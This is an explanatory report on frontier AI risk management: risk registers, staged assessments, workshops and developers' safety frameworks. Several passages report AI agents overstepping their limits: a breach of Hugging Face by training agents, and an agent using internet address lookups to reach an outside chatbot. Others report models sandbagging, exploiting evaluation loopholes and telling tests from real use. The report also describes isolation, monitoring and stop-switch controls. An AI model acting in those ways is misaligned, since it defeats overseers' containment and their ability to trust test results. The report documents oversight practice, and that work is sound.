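# How frontier AI developers plan for safety: risk registers, staged assessments and stakeholder processes

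## What risk registers, staged assessments and stakeholder workshops are

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. They run internal processes to find ways a model could cause serious harm, decide how much of that risk to accept, and put safeguards in place. A risk register is a maintained record of the risks the company has found. A staged assessment is a review that a model must pass before it moves to the next stage, such as from internal use to public release. A facilitated workshop is a structured meeting in which a neutral chair draws out and records the judgements of invited participants. Many developers also publish a safety framework, which is their policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks. Much of this is voluntary, and people who study it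 disagree about whether it restrains companies or mostly produces paperwork.

These tools all began outside AI. Drilling companies, medical device makers and government departments use versions of them, and the vocabulary comes from those fields.

### The risk management cycle

The usual reference is ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. Its process has three stages: setting the scope, context and criteria; assessing risks by identifying, analysing and evaluating them; and treating them. Recording, review and consultation accompany all three.

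Suppose a company operates a gas well near a village. It first sets the scope of the exercise, which will cover the well from the reservoir up to the valve at the surface and leave the pipeline to someone else. It also sets criteria for judging whether a risk matters. The company says it will accept at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that a leak kills anybody. This limit is its risk tolerance. (All figures in this example are invented.)

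Identification means finding and describing what could go wrong. The engineers go through inspection records, talk to the crew and ask the villagers what they have smelled. They learn that the steel casing is corroding and that gas could escape through it towards the houses. Analysis means working out how likely this is and how bad it would be. If the chance of a leak is 1 in 100 a year, and 1 leak in 20 would kill someone, the yearly chance of a fatal leak is 1/100 × 1/20, or 1 in 2,000. Evaluation means comparing that result with the criteria. The risk is five times what the company said it would accept, so the company has to act.

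Treatment means choosing what to do about a risk. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the British government's guidance for public bodies, lists the options: stop the activity, change the likelihood, change the consequences, share the risk through a contract, or retain it by informed decision. An organisation may also take on more risk to pursue an opportunity. The gas company decides to install a new lining, which cuts the chance of a leak to 1 in 500, and a detector that shuts the well automatically, so that only 1 leak in 40 would kill someone. The residual risk, which remains after these safeguards are in place, is 1/500 × 1/40, or 1 in 20,000, which is within tolerance. Because steel keeps corroding and villages grow, the company has to review the figures every year and after any incident. The Orange Book notes that organisations often present these steps as a sequence but repeat them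 in practice.

Standards differ on what "risk" means. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of its vocabulary standard, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers a missed sale as well as a death. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the narrower sense found in safety standards, the probability and severity of harm to people. They also write "mitigation" where ISO 31000 has "treatment", because some treatments don't reduce harm. Insurance, for example, would protect the gas company's accounts but not the villagers. An AI developer's records can be ambiguous in the same way, since a lawsuit and a biological attack may both count as risks.

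The arithmetic is harder to apply to frontier AI. A gas company can draw on years of failure records for valves and casings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, acknowledges that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that the numbers developers do give often come from experts rather than historical data.

### The register, the assessment and the workshop

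ISO defines a risk register as a "record of information about identified risks". The Serbian standards institute, which reproduces the definition in ISS's *регистар ризика*, its online entry for the term, adds ISO's note that the record covers likelihood, consequences, treatments and risk owners. A risk owner is the person answerable for a recorded risk and for the measures against it; ISO requires that this person have the authority to manage the risk as well as the accountability. For the gas well, one entry might look like this:

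| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Gas escapes through corroded casing and reaches houses |
| Likelihood | Leak: 1 in 100 a year; death if there is a leak: 1 in 20 |
| Consequence | Deaths among residents |
| Risk owner | The well integrity manager, by name |
| Treatment | Automatic shut-off by 31 March; new lining by 30 June |
| Residual risk | 1 in 20,000 a year once both are in place |
| Status in April | Shut-off working; lining on order |

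The last line matters most to anyone who lives nearby, because with the shut-off working and the old casing still in the ground, the yearly risk is 1/100 × 1/40, or 1 in 4,000, which is above the company's own limit. The drilling industry's definition of a risk register addresses this kind of gap by including follow-up. The IADC Lexicon's *Risk Register*, a glossary entry from the International Association of Drilling Contractors, describes the register as a tool to "record, follow up and close out actions", with a responsible party, a due date and a status for each. ISO's general definition doesn't require anyone to return to the list after writing it.

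Many registers score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 instead of using probabilities, then multiply the two scores to rank the risks. This is quick, but it gives a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) the same score as a constant nuisance (5 × 1). Some practitioners correct for this by adding the impact score to the product, which gives the catastrophe 10 and the nuisance 6.

A staged assessment is meant to make someone decide, at a fixed point in a project, whether the work can go on. A drilling company might hold one before drilling, another before the first gas flows and another before restarting after a repair. For an AI model, the natural points are the start of internal use and public release. Each assessment should produce a decision to proceed, proceed on conditions or stop, along with the evidence behind it and the name of whoever made it. A test produces only a result, for example that the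 model solved 40% of a set of hacking problems.

Stakeholder workshops are meant to gather knowledge that no single department holds, for use in both the risk register and the staged assessments. A good chair will often have participants write down their ratings before anyone speaks, so that the most senior person does not decide the result. A workshop should produce new entries for the register, ratings with reasons, and a note of who disagreed. In AI, the Frontier Model Forum describes workshops that bring AI researchers together with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. It also describes tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how an attack or accident might unfold.

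Stakeholders include more than such specialists. ISO defines a stakeholder as any person or organisation that can affect a decision, is affected by it, or believes it is affected. By that definition, the villagers, who have to live with the result, belong in the process as much as the corrosion engineer, who is there for his knowledge of steel. A meeting with many experts can still leave out everyone who bears the risk.

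### How AI developers came to have safety frameworks

A safety framework applies this cycle to a small group of extreme risks. It usually begins with threat models, step-by-step accounts of how a model could lead to a particular harm. The most common ones concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that studies what AI models can do. The developer uses these threat models to set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. For instance, one of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give a "novice", someone with basic technical training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer then judges whether the safeguards bring the remaining risk low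 enough for release. The thresholds partly serve the same purpose as the gas company's one in 10,000 figure, though most developers state them in words.

METR introduced the idea of "if-then" safety promises in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy based on it, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year. The Frontier Model Forum explains the timing by saying that conventional risk management may not be adequate for the most severe dangers, some of which depend on abilities that no model yet has. An "if-then" promise suits such dangers because the developer commits in advance to the conditions under which it must build costly safeguards, but doesn't have to build them for a danger that may never arrive.

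At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR listed twelve that December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Twelve still seems the best figure for 2026, because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June, records updates by companies already on the list and no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. The Frontier Model Forum says "more than a dozen", but it may be counting differently. In its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR sets apart IBM, which has summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe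 risks, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on devices.

By METR's count, nine of the twelve safety policies contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give them for halting development. The policies were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

### When a commitment binds

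All of these documents contain promises, and some promises are much easier to walk away from than others. A working test helps to sort them. A commitment binds a developer when it meets four conditions:

1. The wording is clear enough for a reader to recognise a breach.
2. Somebody is in a position to detect one.
3. A breach has a consequence, such as a fine, damages or a lost contract.
4. The developer cannot rewrite the promise at will.

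This is a rule of thumb, not a substitute for contract law, and it does not measure whether a promise is worth having. A company could make a strongly binding promise to do something trivial. It could also keep a promise for years out of conviction, even if that promise fails on all four counts.

A developer that publishes only the sentence "we will test every model before release" on its website could do very little and still claim to have kept its word. "Test" might mean six weeks of work by specialists or an afternoon of typing in questions. "Every model" may or may not include an updated version of last month's model, and "release" may or may not include early access for selected customers. A better sentence would name the tests, say that they apply to the final version of the model, and require them to be finished before anyone outside the company can use it.

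Even the better sentence does not fully meet the second condition, because outsiders can see that a model is on sale but not whether or when the tests took place. Employees who are free to speak can tell them, and an outside assessor with access to the records can check.

Nobody is obliged to impose consequences if the developer breaks the bare promise. Journalists may write about a breach, and customers may or may not care. If the same promise were in a contract with a large customer, that customer could sue or leave.

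A promise on a company's own website is weakest on the fourth condition, because the company can edit the page the day before it would breach the promise. Developers routinely revise their frameworks. METR's archive, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. That alone does not show that any promise has weakened, since all twelve developers on METR's list provide for updates and a revision can tighten a threshold as easily as loosen it. But anyone who wants to hold a developer to a particular sentence has to check first that it is still in the current version.

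## How developers identify risks and record them

Developers usually start from dangers that the field already worries about, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and work out how their own models could contribute to each. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that nine of the twelve published safety frameworks cover two to four such areas. Their organisation, SaferAI, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The scores cover only what companies put in their frameworks, so a company with good private records can still score badly.

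Using a ready-made list of risks saves time, but a company should be able to explain why it leaves other risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a developer based in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.) Cohere, a Canadian developer, excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and models that copy themselves because it considers research into their likelihood methodologically immature. That is a reason to doubt the estimates, but it doesn't show that the risks are small.

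### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains explicit rules for choosing which risks to follow most closely. OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
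3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using older tools, such as those available in 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

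Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI measures capabilities in these areas for each release the framework covers and prepares safeguards in advance.

The risk of a model helping with biological weapons fits the criteria well. Experts can describe the path from an idea to the release of a pathogen, and OpenAI tests what a model can contribute at each of five stages along it. An outbreak could kill thousands, and nobody could reverse it. The "net new" criterion concerns what the model adds, so the model has not created the risk if a beginner could have got equally far with a search engine in 2021.

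The second criterion can keep a grave danger off the main list, as it did with nuclear weapons. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones, but it says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. In 2025 it therefore moved both to a lower tier, the "Research Categories", which also includes long-range autonomy, self-replication, the undermining of safeguards, and sandbagging (a model performing worse on a test than it could). OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these areas and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible, but it does not promise the full set of thresholds and safeguards.

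It may also be getting harder to establish that a risk can be measured. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company's test could therefore appear to track a danger and still miss it. If a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on tests, OpenAI's approach is to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

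The criteria may change. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its model Astra neared the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### From a category to a threat model

A threat model breaks a broad risk such as "cyberattack" into steps specific enough to test and assign. One of Meta's threat models, reproduced by Stelling and colleagues, begins with a catastrophic outcome in which an AI system takes over a well-protected corporate network without human help at any stage. Meta then describes how this could happen. The system gets into the network, finds sensitive data, gains wider access, moves between machines and steals trade secrets or demands a ransom, all for much less than criminals would charge. Finally, Meta names an ability that would make this possible: solving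 complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional.

This gives the testers something to measure and shows the security team where to intervene. If the model can break in but can't move between machines, the attack stalls there. If a later model can do both, the old conclusion no longer holds and someone has to reassess the risk.

Meta and xAI had the highest scores for threat modelling, at 41% and 31%. xAI's framework sets out five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues found no company that published a probability or severity for its threat models, or that committed to updating them with the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model misbehave. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews and approves the threat models.

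### Looking for risks that nobody has listed

A threat model includes only the risks that its writers think of. For example, a team that tests whether a model helps with pathogens may never notice that the model has become good at blackmail. Open-ended red teaming is meant to catch such unforeseen risks. Testers explore the model without a fixed target and report any new kind of harm they find.

None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for committing to a process of this kind. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because the practice does not appear in the framework they assessed and they could not tell whether it had continued. Companies may well be doing more of this than they promise, but outsiders have no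 commitment to hold them to.

The scores are a little better for finding new risks once a model is in use. Meta and Cohere each received 50%, Meta partly because it holds workshops to look for new threats. Meta also received 75% for saying it could add "entirely new risk domains" to its assessments. However, its process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from end to end, so a model that helps with half of an attack might not trigger it. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or below for finding new risk areas after release.

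Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories first list the large-scale risks their model might pose, then analyse the characteristics of those risks and decide which count as "systemic". Whatever they decide, they must also assess four named risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They then write scenarios of how each systemic risk could lead to harm.

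OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, publicly summarizes how the company meets the Code and California's law on frontier AI. To identify risks, OpenAI draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, specialists in each field, industry bodies and governments. It arrives at exactly the four risks named in the Code. The summary doesn't list the candidates that OpenAI considered and rejected, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI looked hard and found nothing else that qualified, or didn't look far beyond the required list. A good register would record rejected candidates and the reason for each rejection, so that someone could reopen the question when the facts changed.

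The two OpenAI documents also set different minimum levels of harm. The one written for regulators includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would meet only the first threshold.

### What outsiders can see of the registers

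Outsiders mostly can't see frontier developers' internal risk registers. NVIDIA comes closest to describing one. Its framework refers to a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards", which it has "mapped to assets". Presumably an engineer can look up a product or system and find its hazards. Outsiders can't tell from this description whether the entries are current or whether anybody acts on them.

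Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA and OpenAI 75% each for risk tracking, the highest scores, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta 50%. NVIDIA earned its score for the repository, and OpenAI for its investment in tests that show when a model has reached a capability threshold. Such tests are valuable, perhaps more so than a well-kept list of risks, but they can't show whether a safeguard is behind schedule. It is unclear how the three companies that scored 50% bring together their information about risks.

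When a model reaches a capability threshold, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report for the planned release, which has many of the same contents as a risk register. It covers the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the residual risk and any limits to the information. The published outline has no field for an owner or a deadline. Each report also concerns one deployment, whereas developers have to maintain a register between releases, including while a model is still in training.

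OpenAI has since argued for more documentation at that earlier point. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task.)

Developers are weaker at assigning ownership of risks than at tracking them. Microsoft scored 75% because it gives designated senior executives authority over risks. NVIDIA and Anthropic scored 50%, and the other nine companies scored 25% or less, seven of them 10% or less. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but its framework did not make clear whether that person owned all the AI risks or advised the people who did. The assessment used the May 2025 version of the framework, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026.

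OpenAI's framework for regulators assigns responsibility to OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. This establishes which company answers to which authority, but it doesn't specify whom an engineer should contact after discovering a flaw in a training environment, or who is allowed to stop the run.

### An example of a register entry

A useful entry has to let someone who missed the discussion understand the risk and see what must happen next. In the example below, an AI agent, a model that can take actions with software tools, reaches the live internet while still in training. The company, figures and dates are invented, but the danger is real. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet. The company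 also has teams of its strongest models test the barriers for weaknesses by trying to get out.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An agent in training reaches the live internet |
| Threat model | The agent finds a gap in the network filter and uses it to finish its task |
| Likelihood before the new control | 2% per training run; about 64% over the 50 runs planned this year |
| Consequence | Anything from an unapproved web search to a break-in at another organisation |
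| Risk owner | The head of training infrastructure, by name, with authority to stop any run |
| Control | A second network barrier that stops nine in ten escapes |
| Residual risk | 0.2% per run; about 10% over 50 runs |
| Risk tolerance | 5% over the year |
| Triggers for an early review | Any contact with an outside address; an escape during red teaming; a more capable model; plans for more than 50 runs |
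| Review date | 1 March, then every three months |
| Status | Above tolerance; new runs on hold |

The likelihood is easy to underestimate because a small risk per run accumulates over many runs. With a 2% risk of escape per run, the chance of getting through all 50 runs without an escape is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of at least one escape. The second barrier reduces the risk per run to 0.2%. The chance of 50 clean runs is then 0.998 to the power of 50, or about 90%, which leaves a residual risk of about 10%.

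This is a large improvement, but the risk is still above the 5% that the invented company has said it will accept. The owner could bring it down to 4.9% by using barriers that stop 19 escapes in 20, or by keeping the existing barrier and doing only 25 runs. The owner could also ask the company to raise its tolerance, in which case the register should show who agreed to that and why.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which may be wrong. Suppose all 50 runs use the same network filter, and the 2% is the chance that this filter has a hole. The chance of at least one escape during the year would then be nearer 2% than 64%, but if the hole existed, agents might escape in run after run. The company would want to inspect the filter before the first run and stop all runs after one escape.

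The 2% is also a guess until there is evidence for it. At 1% per run, the yearly chance of an escape before the new barrier would be about 40%, and at 4% it would be about 87%. The "nine in ten" is also uncertain because it comes from tests with existing models. A more capable model might get through more often, so the arrival of such a model triggers a review before 1 March. The 10% is only the chance that an agent gets out, and most escapes might involve nothing worse than a web search, so someone also has to estimate how much harm an escape would do.

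### What a likelihood-severity matrix hides

Many organisations would score this entry from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity and plot the scores on a coloured grid. Some AI developers use related methods. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described the main defects of such grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), and a small invented example can show them.

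A company might divide likelihood into five equal bands, so that anything below 20% scores 1 and anything from 20% to 40% scores 2. It might give a severity score of 3 to harms that would kill between 100 and 1,000 people.

| Invented risk | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Matrix score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical release | 0.1% | 900 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.9 |
| Attack on a power grid | 19% | 900 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 171 |
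| Hospital computer failure | 21% | 110 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 23 |

The chemical release and the attack on the grid fall in the same band and get the same score, although the attack is 190 times as likely. A manager who looked only at the matrix would have no reason to deal with one before the other. The hospital failure scores twice as high as the attack, but its expected death toll is only about a seventh of the attack's. The matrix ranks these two risks in the wrong order, so a company that spent its safety budget from the top of the list down would fund work on the hospital failure before work on the attack.

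Bands also conceal progress. Reducing the chance of the attack on the grid from 19% to 1% would leave its score at 3, while reducing the chance of the hospital failure from 21% to 19% would halve its score. Staff judged by their scores would have a strong incentive to work on the hospital computers.

The internet entry's likelihood score also depends on the period it covers. The escape has a 2% chance of happening per run, which scores 1, and a 64% chance over the year, which scores 4. Both scores are correct, so whoever fills in the form can change the entry's colour by deciding whether to score the risk per run or over the year.

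Matrices are still useful. In frontier AI, people often can't tell whether a risk is nearer 0.1% or 19%, and a precise number would imply knowledge they don't have. A group can also use a matrix to sort 60 risks in an afternoon. But the register should record the range people had in mind, the period it covers and the reasons for it next to the score, because the colour alone isn't enough to decide whether a training run can go ahead.

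### Risks that nobody owns

A risk can't get even a bad score if it never reaches the list, or if it drops off. The risk researcher Andrew Maynard writes about such "orphan risks" in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 preprint. He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. (He rewrote the paper from a draft he had produced with Anthropic's model Fable 5, which is worth knowing since Anthropic is one of the companies he studies.)

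Maynard's main example is persuasion. It was one of four risks tracked in OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, and had its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, much of the same subject returned as "harmful manipulation" in the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators.

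Maynard sees little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in between, and thinks regulators had begun to influence the list. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it. He identifies four filters that determine which risks survive in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. A slow loss of trust in what people read online would do badly on several of these. It is hard to test for before a release and has no obvious death toll, and a company that made its product less persuasive might lose customers to one that didn't.

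"Orphan" is a slightly strong word for persuasion, because OpenAI still had people working on it, and Maynard accepts that these responses were real. But OpenAI dropped the public commitment, with thresholds that an outsider could compare from one version to the next. The return of the subject in 2026 shows that the contents of a developer's list depend partly on who the list is for. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong to drop persuasion, since lawmakers can also misjudge risks.

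OpenAI replies that it kept the list short, with a high bar for inclusion, so that the most severe risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". It says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Google DeepMind (2025) gives a similar reason for narrowing its definitions of critical capabilities, although in April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas.

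Each risk category a developer tracks needs a threat model, tests for each major release, and safeguards that must be built and checked. A company that tried to do all of this for 40 risks would probably do most of it badly, and its pathogen experts might spend their time on paperwork about other risks.

The argument supports keeping the list of risks for expensive testing short, but it is a much weaker reason to leave a risk out of the records altogether, because a register entry with an owner and a review date takes little work. OpenAI already had a middle tier, its Research Categories, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had left persuasion out of even this tier. He agreed that parts of the problem needed a response from society, but thought OpenAI still had to do its share.

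OpenAI's list of risks for regulators now includes harmful manipulation, but in less detail than the other three risks. OpenAI has set out three tiers of capability for each of the other three. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

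## How a model passes from training to release

Before the public can use a frontier model, the company's staff spend weeks or months training it, testing it and often using it in their own work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all review models at some of these stages, but they differ in what they write down, who reads it and who can stop a model from moving to the next stage.

### OpenAI's two reports

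OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels for the dangers it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it could make an existing path to severe harm easier to follow, and "Critical" if it could create a new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release.

Staff first write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has reached one of these levels. OpenAI uses automated tests that it can repeat each time it improves a model, and slower "deep dives" by experts to check that the automated tests measure the right things. If the model has reached a level, staff then write a Safeguards Report.

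Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges the residual risk and recommends whether to approve the release, test further or strengthen the protections. Leadership makes the decision, and under OpenAI's framework it can reject the group's advice. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, and the board can reverse leadership's decision.

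Leaders who also answer for the company's revenue therefore make the decision, with advice from the people who know most about the model's dangers. One reason for this arrangement is that a chief executive is easier to hold responsible for a bad release than an advisory group. But only the directors can overrule leadership, and they have to hear about a disagreement in time to act.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgement, because most tests measure the danger only indirectly. OpenAI explains in its framework for regulators that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't establish that a model has it. For example, a model that fails written questions about growing a virus is unlikely to guide a beginner through the work, but one that answers them all may still be little help when the beginner's cells keep dying. OpenAI therefore also considers red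 teaming, expert advice and more expensive outside tests.

OpenAI leans towards caution when it judges a model's abilities. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a minimum, because users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools.

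If OpenAI accepts the residual risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold, so a later reader can tell when to reopen the decision. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the original reasoning no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or further training. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice.

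The weak point is OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomed its clearer structure but objected that it did not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The Safety Advisory Group and leadership decide case by case what "sufficiently" means, so a reader can check whether OpenAI wrote a Safeguards Report more easily than whether the safeguards were good enough.

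### Which version of the framework is in force

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework still appears to apply, since the company was rewriting it in August 2026 but seems not to have replaced it by late November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, used the existing framework to rate Astra as the company's first Critical model. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

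OpenAI thus made its most serious rating so far under rules it had already decided to rewrite. This leaves outsiders unsure which of the company's newer practices are firm requirements, though it doesn't make the rating wrong.

When OpenAI published its framework for regulators in May 2026, it said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document has stricter rules for its own revision. OpenAI's legal staff oversee changes, and the company must publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

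### Research, internal deployment and external deployment

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described three stages in a model's development and release. During research, staff train and test the model in an isolated environment. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work outside that environment. External deployment makes it available to customers. OpenAI says it evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model can advance.

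The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring in the research stage because it does not yet trust the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Models at this stage have not completed their safety training, and researchers may run them on a much larger scale than any customer would, with no person checking each action. For example, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem.

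OpenAI has built a central "Control Room" that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The systems that run the model carry out the stop, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into an experiment. If the Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

A fast switch helps only once somebody has decided to use it. On 20 September, an agent in a training task exploited the network's internet address lookups to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI still took two and a half hours to stop the work, and the switch's 35 seconds would have been a very small part of that delay.

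Before employees can use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can spot its mistakes. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' past work with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model would have behaved. These replays resemble the work the model is about to do more closely than invented tests do.

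Once the model is deployed internally, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. It adds the same filters against biological and cyber misuse that it uses for the public, and monitors everything the model does, looking especially for confidential data leaving the company. Staff who use Codex must normally also use a tool that flags risky actions and sends them back for approval.

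A public release brings in people who will try to make the model cause harm. OpenAI runs more evaluations, attacks the model with automated tools and publishes the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Outside testers also examine its most capable models. Staff recheck the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. After release, OpenAI investigates suspicious use across several accounts, which can reveal a plan that no single conversation would show.

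OpenAI explains what it checks at each of the three stages more clearly than who decides. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. This wording allows a model to move into internal use without the group seeing it. A stronger rule would name the person who signs each review and specify which models must go to the group.

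### Safety cases for training

Most of these checks happen after a model is trained, but a model can also cause harm during training. OpenAI therefore hopes to raise the documentation it wants for frontier training runs to the standard of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces safety cases to safety-critical industries.

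A safety case explains why test results support a claim about safety. For a training run, it might claim that agents cannot reach the internet, describe the barriers, and report how often a red team tried and failed to get out. It would then have to explain why those failures are evidence about next week's model, since a model in training, unlike an aircraft being certified, is supposed to become more capable. The evidence can go out of date before the run is over, so a good case would name the changes in ability that require new tests.

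OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents where a model acts against its developers' intentions. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into set practices.

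Seven weeks later, OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. This can be consistent with the earlier statement, since a company can start writing such arguments before it writes them well. But the term "safety case" owes its reputation to industries where these arguments are much more mature, and OpenAI's documents may not yet deserve that reputation.

### Anthropic's roadmap and risk reports

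Anthropic plans by calendar as well as by model. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, drops the company's earlier pledge to pause. It has two main documents, the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the risk reports. The roadmap sets out planned improvements in areas such as security and alignment. These are public goals rather than firm promises, and the company grades its own progress on them. The risk reports, which Anthropic committed to publishing every three to six months, describe the main threat models, what its models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains.

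The risk report and the roadmap are most useful when read together. If a company finds in a risk report that its monitoring would miss a certain kind of sabotage, it should include a plan to fix this in the next roadmap and state in the next risk report whether the fix worked. Readers can then follow one weakness over a year. This would be harder if the documents were published only when a model was released, because each would cover a new model and a new set of tests.

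When reports follow a fixed schedule, a dangerous ability could appear a week after one comes out, and the next might be months away. Anthropic therefore needs a way to reconsider its conclusions between reports, as it does when a new model is much more capable than those the last report covered.

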